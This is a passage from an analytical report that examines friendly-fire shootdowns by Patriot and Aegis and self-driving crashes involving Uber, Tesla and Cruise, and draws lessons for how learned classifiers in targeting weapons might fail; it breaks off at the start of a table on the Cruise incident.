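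The main objection is that people could read Patriot's criteria. The Board of Inquiry could compare the Tornado's flight profile with them, see that it matched, and recommend tighter criteria. With a learned classifier, developers can add descending Tornados to the training data and retrain it, but they then have to test whether the error is gone and whether new ones have appeared elsewhere.

This objection is sound in the Tornado case, although readable criteria did not help the crew. *Machine Failing* quotes Paul Scharre's finding that operational tests had already revealed the risk of Patriot mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Nobody corrected the fault or covered it in operator training. Readable criteria make an error easier to find and fix, but they don't ensure that anyone fixes it.

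The objection is weaker for the F/A-18. Patriot had no learned components, but its false tracks still baffled the people using it. Riggs watched the battalion's commander demand that a Raytheon representative explain what was wrong, and heard the company's trainer admit that he could not reproduce the tracks for practice. If the cause was several radars interfering with one another, nobody would have found it by reading the criteria Patriot used to identify a ballistic missile.

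The two shootdowns are therefore evidence about different parts of a machine-learning weapon. The Tornado shootdown is good evidence about what can happen when a classifier built for one setting operates in another, but poor evidence about which objects a learned model would confuse. A jet descending towards a radar has a flight path like that of an anti-radiation missile, whereas learned image classifiers also confuse things that no person would.

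The F/A-18 shootdown is more useful as a warning about combining sensors. A second detection adds confidence only if it could have come out differently from the first. This is not true of two Patriot radars that interfere with each other, or of two learned models that share a gap in their training data.

### Friendly fire since 2003

A more recent case also involved Aegis. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an F/A-18F that was about to land on the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Both airmen ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second jet, but the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind it. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* gives details from the Navy's investigation. The crew had mistaken the first jet for an anti-ship cruise missile like those Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing at the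 ships.

As with the Tornado, IFF had failed without the right people knowing. The Gettysburg's system had broken down intermittently during the deployment, and the sailors on watch did not know it was not working. The data link that shared positions between ships and aircraft was also unreliable. Navy officials told reporters that the IFF software problem affected other ships and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown.

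The investigators still judged the captain's decision to fire wrong, given all the information available to him. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the misidentification to too little joint training, crew members who did not challenge one another forcefully enough, and poor cohesion across the strike group. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. Faulty software deprived the crew of information that would have identified the jet, but these findings do not identify an over-broad rule as the cause of the cruise-missile label. The Gettysburg shootdown is therefore weaker evidence than the Tornado shootdown about how classifiers fail.

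Even less is known about the three US F-15Es lost over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait* (2026) blamed Kuwaiti air defences. But people familiar with the incident soon told reporters that a Kuwaiti fighter had probably shot the aircraft down, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*, so the incident may not have involved a Patriot.

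*Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reported in late September that public information still did not fully explain why the three US F-15Es were misidentified. If a pilot fired the missiles, the losses reveal little about automated classification in ground-based air defence.

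## The Uber test-car crash in Tempe, 2018

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. The SUV was driving itself, using an experimental system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2022) describes the crash as the first pedestrian death involving an autonomous vehicle. The crash is also the best-known failure of learned perception, although hand-written rules contributed heavily to it, as they did to the Patriot shootdowns.

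The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash mainly from the SUV's recordings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* gives the most detailed timeline. Investigators could check the SUV's speed against separate Volvo recorders, but the record of how the system labelled Herzberg comes only from Uber's data.

### The last 5.6 seconds

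The system combined radar, cameras and a roof-mounted lidar. It could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unidentified. The radar first detected Herzberg when she was about 350 feet away and the SUV was travelling at 44 mph.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later labels) | Static |
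| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the left lane, next to the SUV's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane, fully in its path |

The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses "other" where the table uses "unknown". Both words refer to an object the system could not identify.

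The system planned to pass to the right of the object 1.5 seconds before impact. At 1.2 seconds that plan no longer worked, and the system classified the situation as an emergency. Uber had programmed it to delay emergency braking for one second in case the detection was wrong, so an alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before impact. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the SUV hit Herzberg at 39 mph, and braked afterwards.

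Macrae cites a police calculation that Herzberg needed to walk only another 2.1 feet to get clear of the car. At her walking pace, that would have taken less than half a second.

### How a new label erased the old path

The software labelled each object and then assigned it a goal typical of that label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of travelling along that lane. The software used this goal and the object's tracking history, its previous locations, to predict where it would go next. An object labelled "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was already in the SUV's way.

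Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, but after each change the software treated her as a new object. When the lidar took over from the radar, which had estimated her speed, the system again treated her as a new object and could not determine her velocity.

The road measurements in the final report show how well the discarded positions could have been used to predict Herzberg's path. When the radar detected her, she was about 10 feet from the kerb of the central median. After 1.7 seconds she had just entered the left lane, which began about 20 feet from the kerb, so she was walking at nearly 6 feet per second. The SUV's lane began 13.6 feet further on. Walking straight at the same speed, she would have entered it after another 2.3 seconds, or about 1.6 seconds before the impact. In the recordings, she is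 first partly in the SUV's path 1.5 seconds before the impact.

A very simple projection made 3.9 seconds before impact, when the SUV was about 243 feet away, could have predicted the collision. According to the NTSB, an attentive driver could still have stopped by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds.

Keeping the tracking history might not have been enough. The software classified Herzberg as a bicycle from 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, long enough for her to walk about 6 feet sideways. At first it had no tracking history and treated her as static. From 2.5 seconds it had some history again but still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Apparently it gave more weight to the goal it associated with bicycles than to her observed movement. This explanation is an inference, since the NTSB cautions that path prediction relied on many more factors than its timeline includes.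 Even the prediction that finally triggered the emergency seems to have been wrong, because it had a bicycle in the SUV's lane rather than a person crossing it.

The design also did not account for jaywalking pedestrians. According to both NTSB documents, the software could label people as pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. It might still have predicted a crossing from their observed speed, but only if it kept labelling them as pedestrians. The final report could suggest that the classifier only recognised pedestrians at crosswalks, because it attributes the failure to label Herzberg correctly partly to her crossing away from one.

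### Which parts were learned

The NTSB documents describe what the system did but contain very little about how engineers built it. The final report does not mention a learned model when it describes detection, classification and path prediction. It mentions machine learning later, in a general remark that developing automated driving depends on it.

The best first-hand evidence comes from Matt Ranney, an Uber engineer who worked on simulation. In his talk *Inside a Self-driving Uber*, posted in June 2018, he says that perception was "mostly learned models", trained on scenes in which people had drawn boxes around the objects. Prediction combined hand-coded algorithms with learned models, and the planning stage enforced traffic laws. Slides from a version of the talk given at QCon London 2018, in the month of the crash, also show perception followed by prediction.

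Ryan et al. (2024) say in *What's my role?* that Uber used machine learning both to classify objects and to predict their paths. Their account agrees with Ranney's but leaves out the hand-coded part of prediction, where much of the trouble arose.

A learned classifier therefore probably produced the unstable labels. This is an inference, because Ranney was describing perception as a whole and these labels came from the lidar. Uber has not published the model, its confidence scores or its training data. People walking beside bicycles at night may have been rare in that data, which would make this a case of distribution shift, but nobody outside the company can check.

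Distance may explain some of the early difficulty in classifying Herzberg. The lidar had a range of just over 100 metres and first detected her at about that distance, where an object reflects few laser pulses. But the label changed from bicycle to unknown and back again when she was less than 100 feet (about 30 metres) away, so distance cannot explain all of it.

Existing automation could respond to a scene like this one. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with a moving dummy and a bicycle. A standard Volvo of the same model, using the emergency braking that Uber had switched off, either avoided the dummy or slowed down substantially before hitting it. Volvo also simulated 20 variations of the crash and predicted no collision in 17, but it assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the results are poor evidence about perception.

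The rule that discarded the tracking history was almost certainly a design decision. The NTSB describes it as a fixed procedure, and Uber had replaced the rule by the time it resumed road tests nine months after the crash. The system also treated "other" objects as static and had no jaywalking goal, and both of these look like design decisions too. The cause of the repeated predictions that Herzberg would follow the left lane is less clear, because learned models also contributed to prediction.

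Fixing either the labelling or the tracking might have saved Herzberg. If the software had consistently labelled her a pedestrian, its existing rules could have predicted her crossing from her speed. Even with unstable labels, it could have predicted the crossing without ever identifying her if it had kept a continuous track and given enough weight to her movement. The crash is good evidence that learned labels can be unstable at close range, but not that unstable labels are fatal on their own.

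### Unstable labels in other systems

Many standard tests of image classifiers would not detect this problem, because they score each image separately. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) use the Tempe crash to argue for tests that follow an object over time. They propose requiring a system to label every new object within one second and keep that label until the object disappears. In a sequence from KITTI, a widely used set of driving images, a detector breaks this requirement by changing a cyclist's label to "pedestrian" within a tenth of a second.

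Uber's system would have failed the test as well. But passing it would not have been enough, because a system that labelled Herzberg a vehicle throughout would also pass. Under Uber's rules, the system would then have kept predicting that she would travel along the left lane. Hekmatnejad and colleagues also suggest a looser version, which requires the label to be correct in at least four out of five images. That version would catch a consistently wrong label, but testers would need to know what the object really was.

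Recent classifiers still change an object's label from image to image. In *Multi-Object Tracking Consistently Improves Wildlife Inference*, a 2026 study, a classifier labels a rabbit as a swan and a cat before labelling it correctly. Linking the detections into a track reduced these changes and improved accuracy on all three collections of animal videos, without retraining the classifier.

*BirdRecorder's AI on Sky* (2025) describes a system that identifies birds of prey near wind turbines so that the turbines can shut down. The system tracks each bird and combines the probabilities from successive images until one species stands out, whereas Uber's software dropped an object's tracking history when its label changed.

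To see why this helps, suppose a classifier examines two images of the same object, the three possible labels are equally likely beforehand, and the errors in the two images are independent. Multiplying each label's two probabilities, then rescaling the three products to add up to 100%, gives the combined probabilities.

| | Vehicle | Bicycle | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| First image | 50% | 10% | 40% |
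| Second image | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Combined | 19% | 19% | 62% |

A system that keeps only the top label would change its label from vehicle to bicycle. Combining the images gives pedestrian, which was not the top label in either image. Without Uber's scores, nobody can tell whether combining images would have correctly identified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

Combining a classifier's probabilities across successive images takes time. BirdRecorder needed three to four seconds to exceed 99% accuracy in difficult cases, and Uber's system had only 5.6 seconds from first detection to impact. Successive images of one object are also rarely independent. If the same shadow or odd posture causes the same error in every image, multiplying the probabilities only increases confidence in the wrong answer. Two Patriot radars that interfered with each other could produce false agreement in much the same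 way.

### The cause according to the NTSB

In its official statement of probable cause, which does not mention perception, the NTSB attributed the crash to the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her personal phone had distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up again one second before it.

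The agency listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little to counter their complacency, all of which the agency traced to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transport department's weak oversight of testing.

The details support the criticism of Uber. Its self-driving division had no safety department or dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the videos.

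Uber also had good reason to expect jaywalkers. Its cars had driven that test route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Their training included motorised dummies that simulated jaywalking, but the software had no goal for jaywalking pedestrians. The NTSB concluded that Uber had not adequately managed this known limitation.

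In the 18 months before the Tempe crash, Uber's test cars were in 37 crashes and other incidents while in autonomous mode. The Uber car hit something in only two of them, a bent post in one and a parked car in the other. On their own, these incidents gave little reason to worry about pedestrians.

Macrae analysed 48 investigation reports, company documents and news articles about the crash, and argues that technical faults cannot be separated from the organisation that produced them. He notes, for example, that Uber could put new software on public roads without it first passing a defined set of track tests. This is a fair objection to calling Tempe simply a perception failure. However, an investigation into why a death was not prevented will emphasise supervision, because supervision was the last safeguard. The sequence of labels is useful for predicting how a weapon's software might err,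 whatever the operator was doing.

Court cases have revealed little about the software. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) notes that the Yavapai County Attorney's Office announced no criminal charges, and Ryan et al. write that prosecutors found Uber not criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family out of court.

### Uber's rerun with later software

After the crash, Uber changed its path prediction so that the software kept an object's earlier positions even when the object's label changed. It also added crossing the road away from a crosswalk to the goals the software could predict for a pedestrian, and removed the one-second delay in emergency braking.

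The NTSB asked what difference the changes would have made, so Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. Uber reported that this version correctly labelled Herzberg as a pedestrian when she was about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. The software predicted that she would cross into the SUV's path and started braking more than four seconds before impact, which would have prevented the crash.

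The company ran this test itself. The NTSB reported the result, but neither of its documents describes anyone independently repeating the test. The September software also contained other changes, so the rerun cannot show how much of the improvement came from keeping the tracking history. A correct label at 88 metres suggests that classification had improved too.

Uber's engineers also knew which scene the software had to handle. Ranney describes how they fixed an earlier problem in which a car passed too close to an opening door. They labelled more examples of doors, retrained the model and ran it on the original recordings. Neither NTSB document says whether Uber used the Tempe recordings for training. If it did, success on those recordings would be little evidence that the software could handle another unusual pedestrian.

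Another weakness of replaying recorded data, which Ranney acknowledges, is that the other people in the recording cannot react to what the new software does. This is a minor problem here, because Herzberg would probably have kept walking if the SUV had slowed down. The rerun is reasonable evidence that Uber fixed this failure, but one successful scene is not enough to estimate an error rate.

Cummings argues that developers of AI weapons should not rely on simulation alone, since some of the worst faults in self-driving cars appeared only on real roads. The Tempe crash only partly supports this, because Uber had done a great deal of real-world testing and its operators had seen people jaywalk. Physical tests help only if someone turns the findings into software requirements.

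### The same design in a targeting system

Some military research follows a similar sequence. *An Evidential Reasoning Approach for Aerial Target Classification and Intent Prediction* (2026) proposes software that identifies an aircraft's type from its movement, then applies written rules to label it hostile, non-hostile or suspicious. When predictions conflict, the software assigns degrees of belief to several possible types instead of choosing one. With this method, Uber's software might have classified Herzberg as "vehicle or bicycle" and reported the uncertainty, instead of alternating between labels.

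That is an improvement, but designers must still decide what the system should do when a classification is uncertain. Uber's software could also mark an object as uncertain, with the label "other". The danger came from the rule that an "other" object would stay where it was. In a weapon, the equivalent rule might be to hold fire on unidentified objects or to treat them as threats. The Vincennes crew entered the Iranian airliner as "unknown, assumed enemy", and software could contain the same assumption.

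A targeting system that discarded an object's history after each new label could lose the evidence that someone is a civilian. For example, a drone might observe a van delivering bread for an hour. If the classifier then relabels the van as a military vehicle and the software starts a new track, the system ignores the deliveries. Anyone who sees only the current label will not know that it has just changed, or that the previous hour provided evidence against it.

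Designers can avoid this by using an object's movement to help label it. *Hybrid Adaptive Kalman Filtering for Data-Efficient Joint Tracking and Classification* (2026) describes a method that does something similar for drones, with a separate model of movement for each drone it might be tracking. But such a system can only choose among the movements its designers have modelled. Uber's software had no goal for a jaywalker, and Patriot's criteria had not allowed for a descending friendly jet that failed to identify itself. A weapon might have no category for civilians who run towards an explosion to help the wounded.

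The effect of unstable labels would also depend on how long the system waits before acting. Suppose a classifier has a 1% chance of wrongly labelling a civilian vehicle hostile in each image, and the errors are independent. Over 50 images, the chance of at least one false hostile label is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39%. A weapon that fires on a single hostile label would therefore be very dangerous, but requiring the label to persist would filter out most of these errors. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had a similar problem with rule-based software, since the label would probably have changed if they had waited.

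## Tesla driver-assistance collisions, 2016 to 2026

Tesla sells its driver assistance to the public, so its failures occur on customers' everyday trips, whereas Uber's car in Tempe was an experiment with a paid operator at the wheel. Autopilot, the older product, combines cruise control that keeps a distance from the vehicle ahead with steering that keeps the car in its lane. Full Self-Driving (FSD) also handles city streets. Both require the driver to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment.

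The NTSB investigated four crashes that happened with Autopilot on. The emergency braking did not activate in any of them.

| Crash | What the car hit | Speed at impact | Collision warning | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williston, Florida, May 2016 | Side of a trailer crossing the road | 74 mph | None | 1 |
| Culver City, California, January 2018 | Parked fire truck | 31 mph | 0.49 seconds before impact | 0 |
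| Mountain View, California, March 2018 | End of a concrete barrier | 71 mph | None | 1 |
| Delray Beach, Florida, March 2019 | Side of a trailer crossing the road | 69 mph | None | 1 |

### Two trailers, three years apart

At Williston, a truck turned left across the path of a Tesla Model S on a divided highway. A witness said sun glare was not a problem, and the drivers had up to 10.4 seconds to see each other. Yet the car's logs contain no sign that it detected the truck, either as a moving hazard or as a stationary object.

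NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) concludes that the system "was not designed to, and did not, identify the truck". Tesla had built the emergency braking to recognise vehicles ahead in the same lane. The car could also brake for an object that its camera failed to classify as a vehicle, but only if the radar detected the object too.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, did not consider the failure to brake for crossing traffic a defect. Before closing its investigation in January 2017, it tested a Tesla and a Mercedes on a track. The Tesla avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither car responded effectively to vehicles crossing its path. NHTSA also asked a dozen manufacturers about their emergency braking, and none said they had designed it for crossing traffic.

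The Williston crash was a missing-category failure, in which a system encounters a kind of object its designers did not provide for. The car behaved as if the road were empty, whereas in Tempe Uber's software detected Elaine Herzberg but kept changing her label. The documented gap at Williston is in what the system was designed to do. The NTSB does not say how Tesla or its suppliers trained the camera software, so outsiders cannot tell whether the training images lacked trailers seen from the side.

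Tesla had still not closed that gap at the time of the Delray Beach crash. The car was a newer model with newer software, and a truck pulled out across its lane shortly before dawn. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, Tesla said that the camera system "did not consistently detect and track the truck". The camera and the radar never agreed on an object. Tesla also said that it had not designed the emergency braking for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed.

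So Autopilot still had trouble detecting crossing trucks, although the word "consistently" suggests that the camera sometimes detected this one. After Williston, Tesla had mainly changed how soon the car warned drivers who took their hands off the wheel. The NTSB had also recommended that carmakers block such systems on roads they were not designed for. Tesla never officially replied to the recommendation, and Autopilot still worked on the Delray Beach road, which had 34 side roads and driveways along five miles.

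A third fatal crash of this kind occurred in July 2023, when a Tesla Model Y hit the side of a turning tractor-trailer on a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia (NHTSA, *Additional Information Regarding EA22002*, 2024). NHTSA does not report what the software detected. Three crashes in seven years cannot show how often Teslas brake for crossing trucks, but they do show that a much-publicised failure can recur through several generations of hardware and software.

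### Why radar discards stationary objects

A truck trailer is an excellent radar reflector, so it seems odd that radar did not help. The explanation lies in what a car's radar measures best, which is how quickly an object is getting closer. It calculates this from the change in frequency of the reflected waves. For an object straight ahead,

closing speed = the car's speed − the object's speed in the same direction

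The car at Delray Beach was travelling at 69 mph. A car ahead doing 60 mph would have got closer at 9 mph, while an overhead road sign, a manhole cover or a parked fire truck would have got closer at 69 mph. The trailer was crossing the road at about 11 mph, so its speed in the car's direction was zero. It therefore also got closer at 69 mph and looked stationary to the radar.

Many car radars measure height poorly, which makes it hard to distinguish a sign above the road from a vehicle on it. A car that braked for every strong reflection from a stationary object would also brake for bridges. Engineers therefore often write software that ignores stationary objects, which it identifies because they approach at exactly the car's own speed, or that acts on them only when the camera also detects them.

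The NTSB reports do not establish that such a filter discarded the two trailers, though Tesla's rule that camera and radar must agree is consistent with that explanation. However, the late warning at Culver City shows that Tesla's system did not discard every stationary object.

Requiring a car's camera and radar to agree before it brakes makes false alarms much rarer but misses more common. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the camera detects 90% of crossing trailers, the radar software keeps 50% of them, and the errors are independent. Both sensors report the trailer in only 45% of cases, so the car fails to brake in 55%. But if each sensor alone reports an imaginary obstacle in one scene out of 100, both do so in one out of 10,000. Requiring two sensors to agree before a weapon fires would likewise reduce wrongful attacks, unless the sensors share a fault, as the Patriot radars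 may have.

Carmakers are right to worry about false alarms. Cummings reports in IEEE Spectrum that by May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints of Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y braking suddenly for no apparent reason. NHTSA later closed its investigation, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but did not rule out a defect.

A filter that discards stationary objects is a written rule, like Patriot's criteria for classifying missiles, and an engineer who reads it can predict that it may discard a crossing trailer. To the extent that the filter caused these crashes, they are evidence about rule-based design, and only the camera's part in them is evidence about learned perception.

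### The barrier at Mountain View

The Mountain View car made an error of its own before it failed to detect an obstacle. It was following another car on a Californian highway at a point where an exit lane splits off to the left. A widening triangle of pavement separates the two lanes and ends at a concrete barrier, with a crushable cushion in front. NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* (2020) reconstructs what happened:

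- 5.9 seconds before impact, Autopilot steered left into the triangle.
- 3.9 seconds before impact, it no longer detected the car it had been following. The cruise control began to accelerate from 62 mph towards the 75 mph that the driver had set.
- The car hit the cushion at 71 mph. The driver, who had probably been playing a game on his phone, neither braked nor steered.

The steering error was a perception error. The painted line on the right of the triangle had faded, and Tesla's engineers suspected that the software had either briefly lost track of its lane or found a stronger line on the left. The sun was shining towards the camera, but investigators who drove the route could see the lines. The NTSB attributed the error to limitations of the vision software but never found the exact cause.

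People had also driven into this barrier's crash cushion at least five times in the previous three years, most recently 11 days before the Tesla crash, when a Toyota Prius wrecked it. The road was therefore part of the problem, although a human driver is unlikely to speed up when heading straight towards a barrier.

The second failure, like the one at Williston, involved a missing category. Tesla's collision avoidance, like that of most manufacturers, was built and tested to detect vehicles, and the cushion was not a vehicle. The acceleration is more revealing, because once the car ahead was gone, the cruise control treated the absence of a detected vehicle as a clear road. At Culver City, too, the vehicle in front changed lanes to avoid the fire truck, and the Tesla accelerated into the truck.

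### NHTSA's review of 956 crashes

Individual investigations cannot show whether such crashes are typical. NHTSA's largest study of Autopilot, which it closed in April 2024, comes closer. The agency reviewed 956 crashes from January 2018 to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. As NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) explains, it set aside 489 of them, mostly because it had too little data, another driver was at fault or Autopilot turned out to be off. It sorted the other 467 into three groups:

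| Type of crash | Number |
|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 |
| The car lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 |
| The driver switched off the steering by accident and the car left its lane | 111 |

The frontal crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of the crashes, NHTSA could measure how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard. The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these, or 54%, including 19 in which it was visible for at least ten. It was visible for less than two seconds in only eight. NHTSA also examined how drivers responded in 135 crashes. In 82% of these, the drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

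NHTSA found that the hazard was in plain view for at least five seconds in 54% of the 109 frontal Autopilot crashes with good enough data. The agency used its figures to show that drivers were not watching the road, but they also suggest that sudden hazards do not explain most of the software's failures. The 54% does not apply to all Autopilot crashes, and NHTSA did not publish whether the software in each crash missed the object or detected it and planned badly.

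The figures also do not give a crash rate. Tesla receives automatic crash reports mostly when an airbag or similar device deploys, and airbags deploy in only 18% of the crashes that US police record. NHTSA found Autopilot crashes that Tesla's system had not reported to the company.

In its conclusion about driver supervision, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Tesla had already recalled about two million cars in December 2023, promising better warnings and controls that were harder to confuse. The recall addressed drivers' attention and was not intended to improve detection. On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

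### Full Self-Driving in glare, fog and dust

The current investigations concern FSD, and one is directly about perception. In mid-2021 Tesla began removing radar from its driver assistance and relying on cameras alone. It added software to detect when the cameras could no longer see well enough and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) questions whether this software works. NHTSA opened the investigation in October 2024 over four crashes, and in March 2026 upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which is a more detailed stage. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles.

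By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and was looking at six more incidents. In the crashes it reviewed, the software did not recognise common conditions such as glare, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's records showed more crashes of this kind, and NHTSA found that in each one FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

Tesla began developing an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla also said it could not identify every relevant crash because of limitations in its data and labelling, which led NHTSA to suspect an undercount.

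The most recent step on record is NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July 2026. Tesla had announced a technique called "direct photon-counting" in April 2025 and said it eliminated the effects of glare. NHTSA asked which cars have it and what the tests showed. It also asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it thought relevant to the company's understanding of the limits of cameras. The letter does not disclose the document's contents.

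In October 2025, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD running red lights and driving on the wrong side of the road. It started with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Such errors could come from misperceiving a signal or from choosing a bad action after perceiving it correctly, so they are harder to use as evidence about detection.

The public often cannot see the details of the newest crashes. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal collision in which Tesla's data showed driver assistance in use, but the details were redacted. A month later, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported the same problem with the federal records of three other crashes.

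### Software failure, driver misuse and marketing

Tesla maintains that the driver is responsible. It told the NTSB that Autopilot is safe even on roads without a central divider if the driver pays attention and is prepared to take over. It also argued that limits on where a system may operate do not apply to driver assistance, because the driver decides where to use it. The owner's manual for the Mountain View car contained more than 50 warnings about Autopilot's limitations.

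In both Florida trailer crashes, the NTSB named the truck driver's failure to give way as part of the probable cause, along with the Tesla driver's inattention. An alert driver could have prevented either crash. At Mountain View, the NTSB listed Autopilot's steering first because the car had created the danger.

NHTSA put some of the responsibility for misuse on Tesla's design and marketing. Autopilot switched off its steering when a driver adjusted the wheel, which could discourage drivers from taking part in the driving. The name "Autopilot" suggests that the driver is not in control, whereas Tesla's rivals use words such as "assist" and "team". Cummings has warned regulators to be wary of car companies that blame people for misusing their software.

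On 25 April 2019 a driver in Florida, George McGee, bent down to pick up his phone while his Model S was on Autopilot. The car went through a red light and a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, aged 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. A jury divided the blame in the resulting Benavides case.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla's appeal was before a federal court in July 2026, according to 凤凰网's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report based on coverage by the website Electrek. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia had asked the court to overturn the verdict, or at least to limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, about $129 million.

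The verdict assigns responsibility, but it does not establish why the car failed to stop for a parked vehicle. A successful appeal would not show that the software had detected that vehicle. Tesla's argument about attentive drivers likewise concerns who should have caught the error that occurred.

Some of Tesla's cars will also have no driver to blame if they fail to detect a trailer. On 3 September 2026 the company began commercial service in Austin, Texas, with the Cybercab, which has no permanent steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an audit of how Tesla certified the car.

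### Which findings bear on targeting

More than half of the 467 crashes that NHTSA classified are irrelevant to how a weapon would identify targets. In 145 of them the car lost grip, which is a failure of vehicle control. In another 111 the driver accidentally disconnected the system, which is a problem of interaction between driver and car, as is the dispute over the name "Autopilot". Lane-finding errors also have no obvious military equivalent.

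The danger of a missing category in a weapon system depends on what is missing. A weapon with no category for a certain kind of tank will not attack it. The danger is greater in software that checks for civilians near a target. If it fails to detect people under market awnings and treats "nobody detected" as "nobody there", it could approve a strike on a crowded street. Autopilot failed in the same way when it accelerated towards a barrier it had not detected.

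The crashes in poor visibility are the closest match to battlefield conditions, where smoke and dust are normal. The software often failed to detect that its view had deteriorated, so it did not warn drivers to stop relying on it. This is more serious than the cameras' poor performance in fog, which is expected. An officer reviewing a drone's detections would also need a warning when the drone's view had deteriorated.

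Errors can also repeat across a fleet, because every car with the same software tends to fail in the same situations. Suppose 100 human crews each have a 1% chance of mistaking a certain type of ambulance for a military truck. On average, one crew makes the mistake. If 100 weapons instead share one model, and there is a 1% chance that the model always makes this mistake, the average is still one error, but either all 100 weapons make it or none do.

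Tesla shows how uniform a fleet's software can be. The NTSB reported that by March 2019, 99.8% of Tesla's US cars had received a vision-software update that had failed to reach the Mountain View car in 13 attempts. The crash record is weaker evidence that the cars made identical errors. NHTSA found the same types of crash across all models and hardware versions, but it defined those types by what the car hit and how the driver reacted. The three trailer crashes also involved different versions of the system.

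Patriot batteries used common criteria, so shared errors can also occur without machine learning. But if retraining a learned model to fix one error introduces another, the update spreads the new error to every copy. Tesla's internal documents frequently use "regressions" as a measure of performance, and NHTSA has asked the company to define the term.

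## Driverless taxis from Cruise and Waymo

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, put driverless taxis on public roads. When the software errs, no driver can brake or be held responsible. These taxis therefore resemble a weapon acting alone more closely than Uber's test car or a Tesla on Autopilot does.

### How the Cruise taxi came to drag a pedestrian

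At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver set off from the same traffic light in San Francisco. A woman was crossing the road ahead of them against the pedestrian signal. She cleared the taxi's lane but stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the taxi. The taxi also hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath.

Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) published Exponent's review, with many redactions, together with a law firm's report on the company's failure to tell regulators plainly about the dragging. The times below are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

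| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
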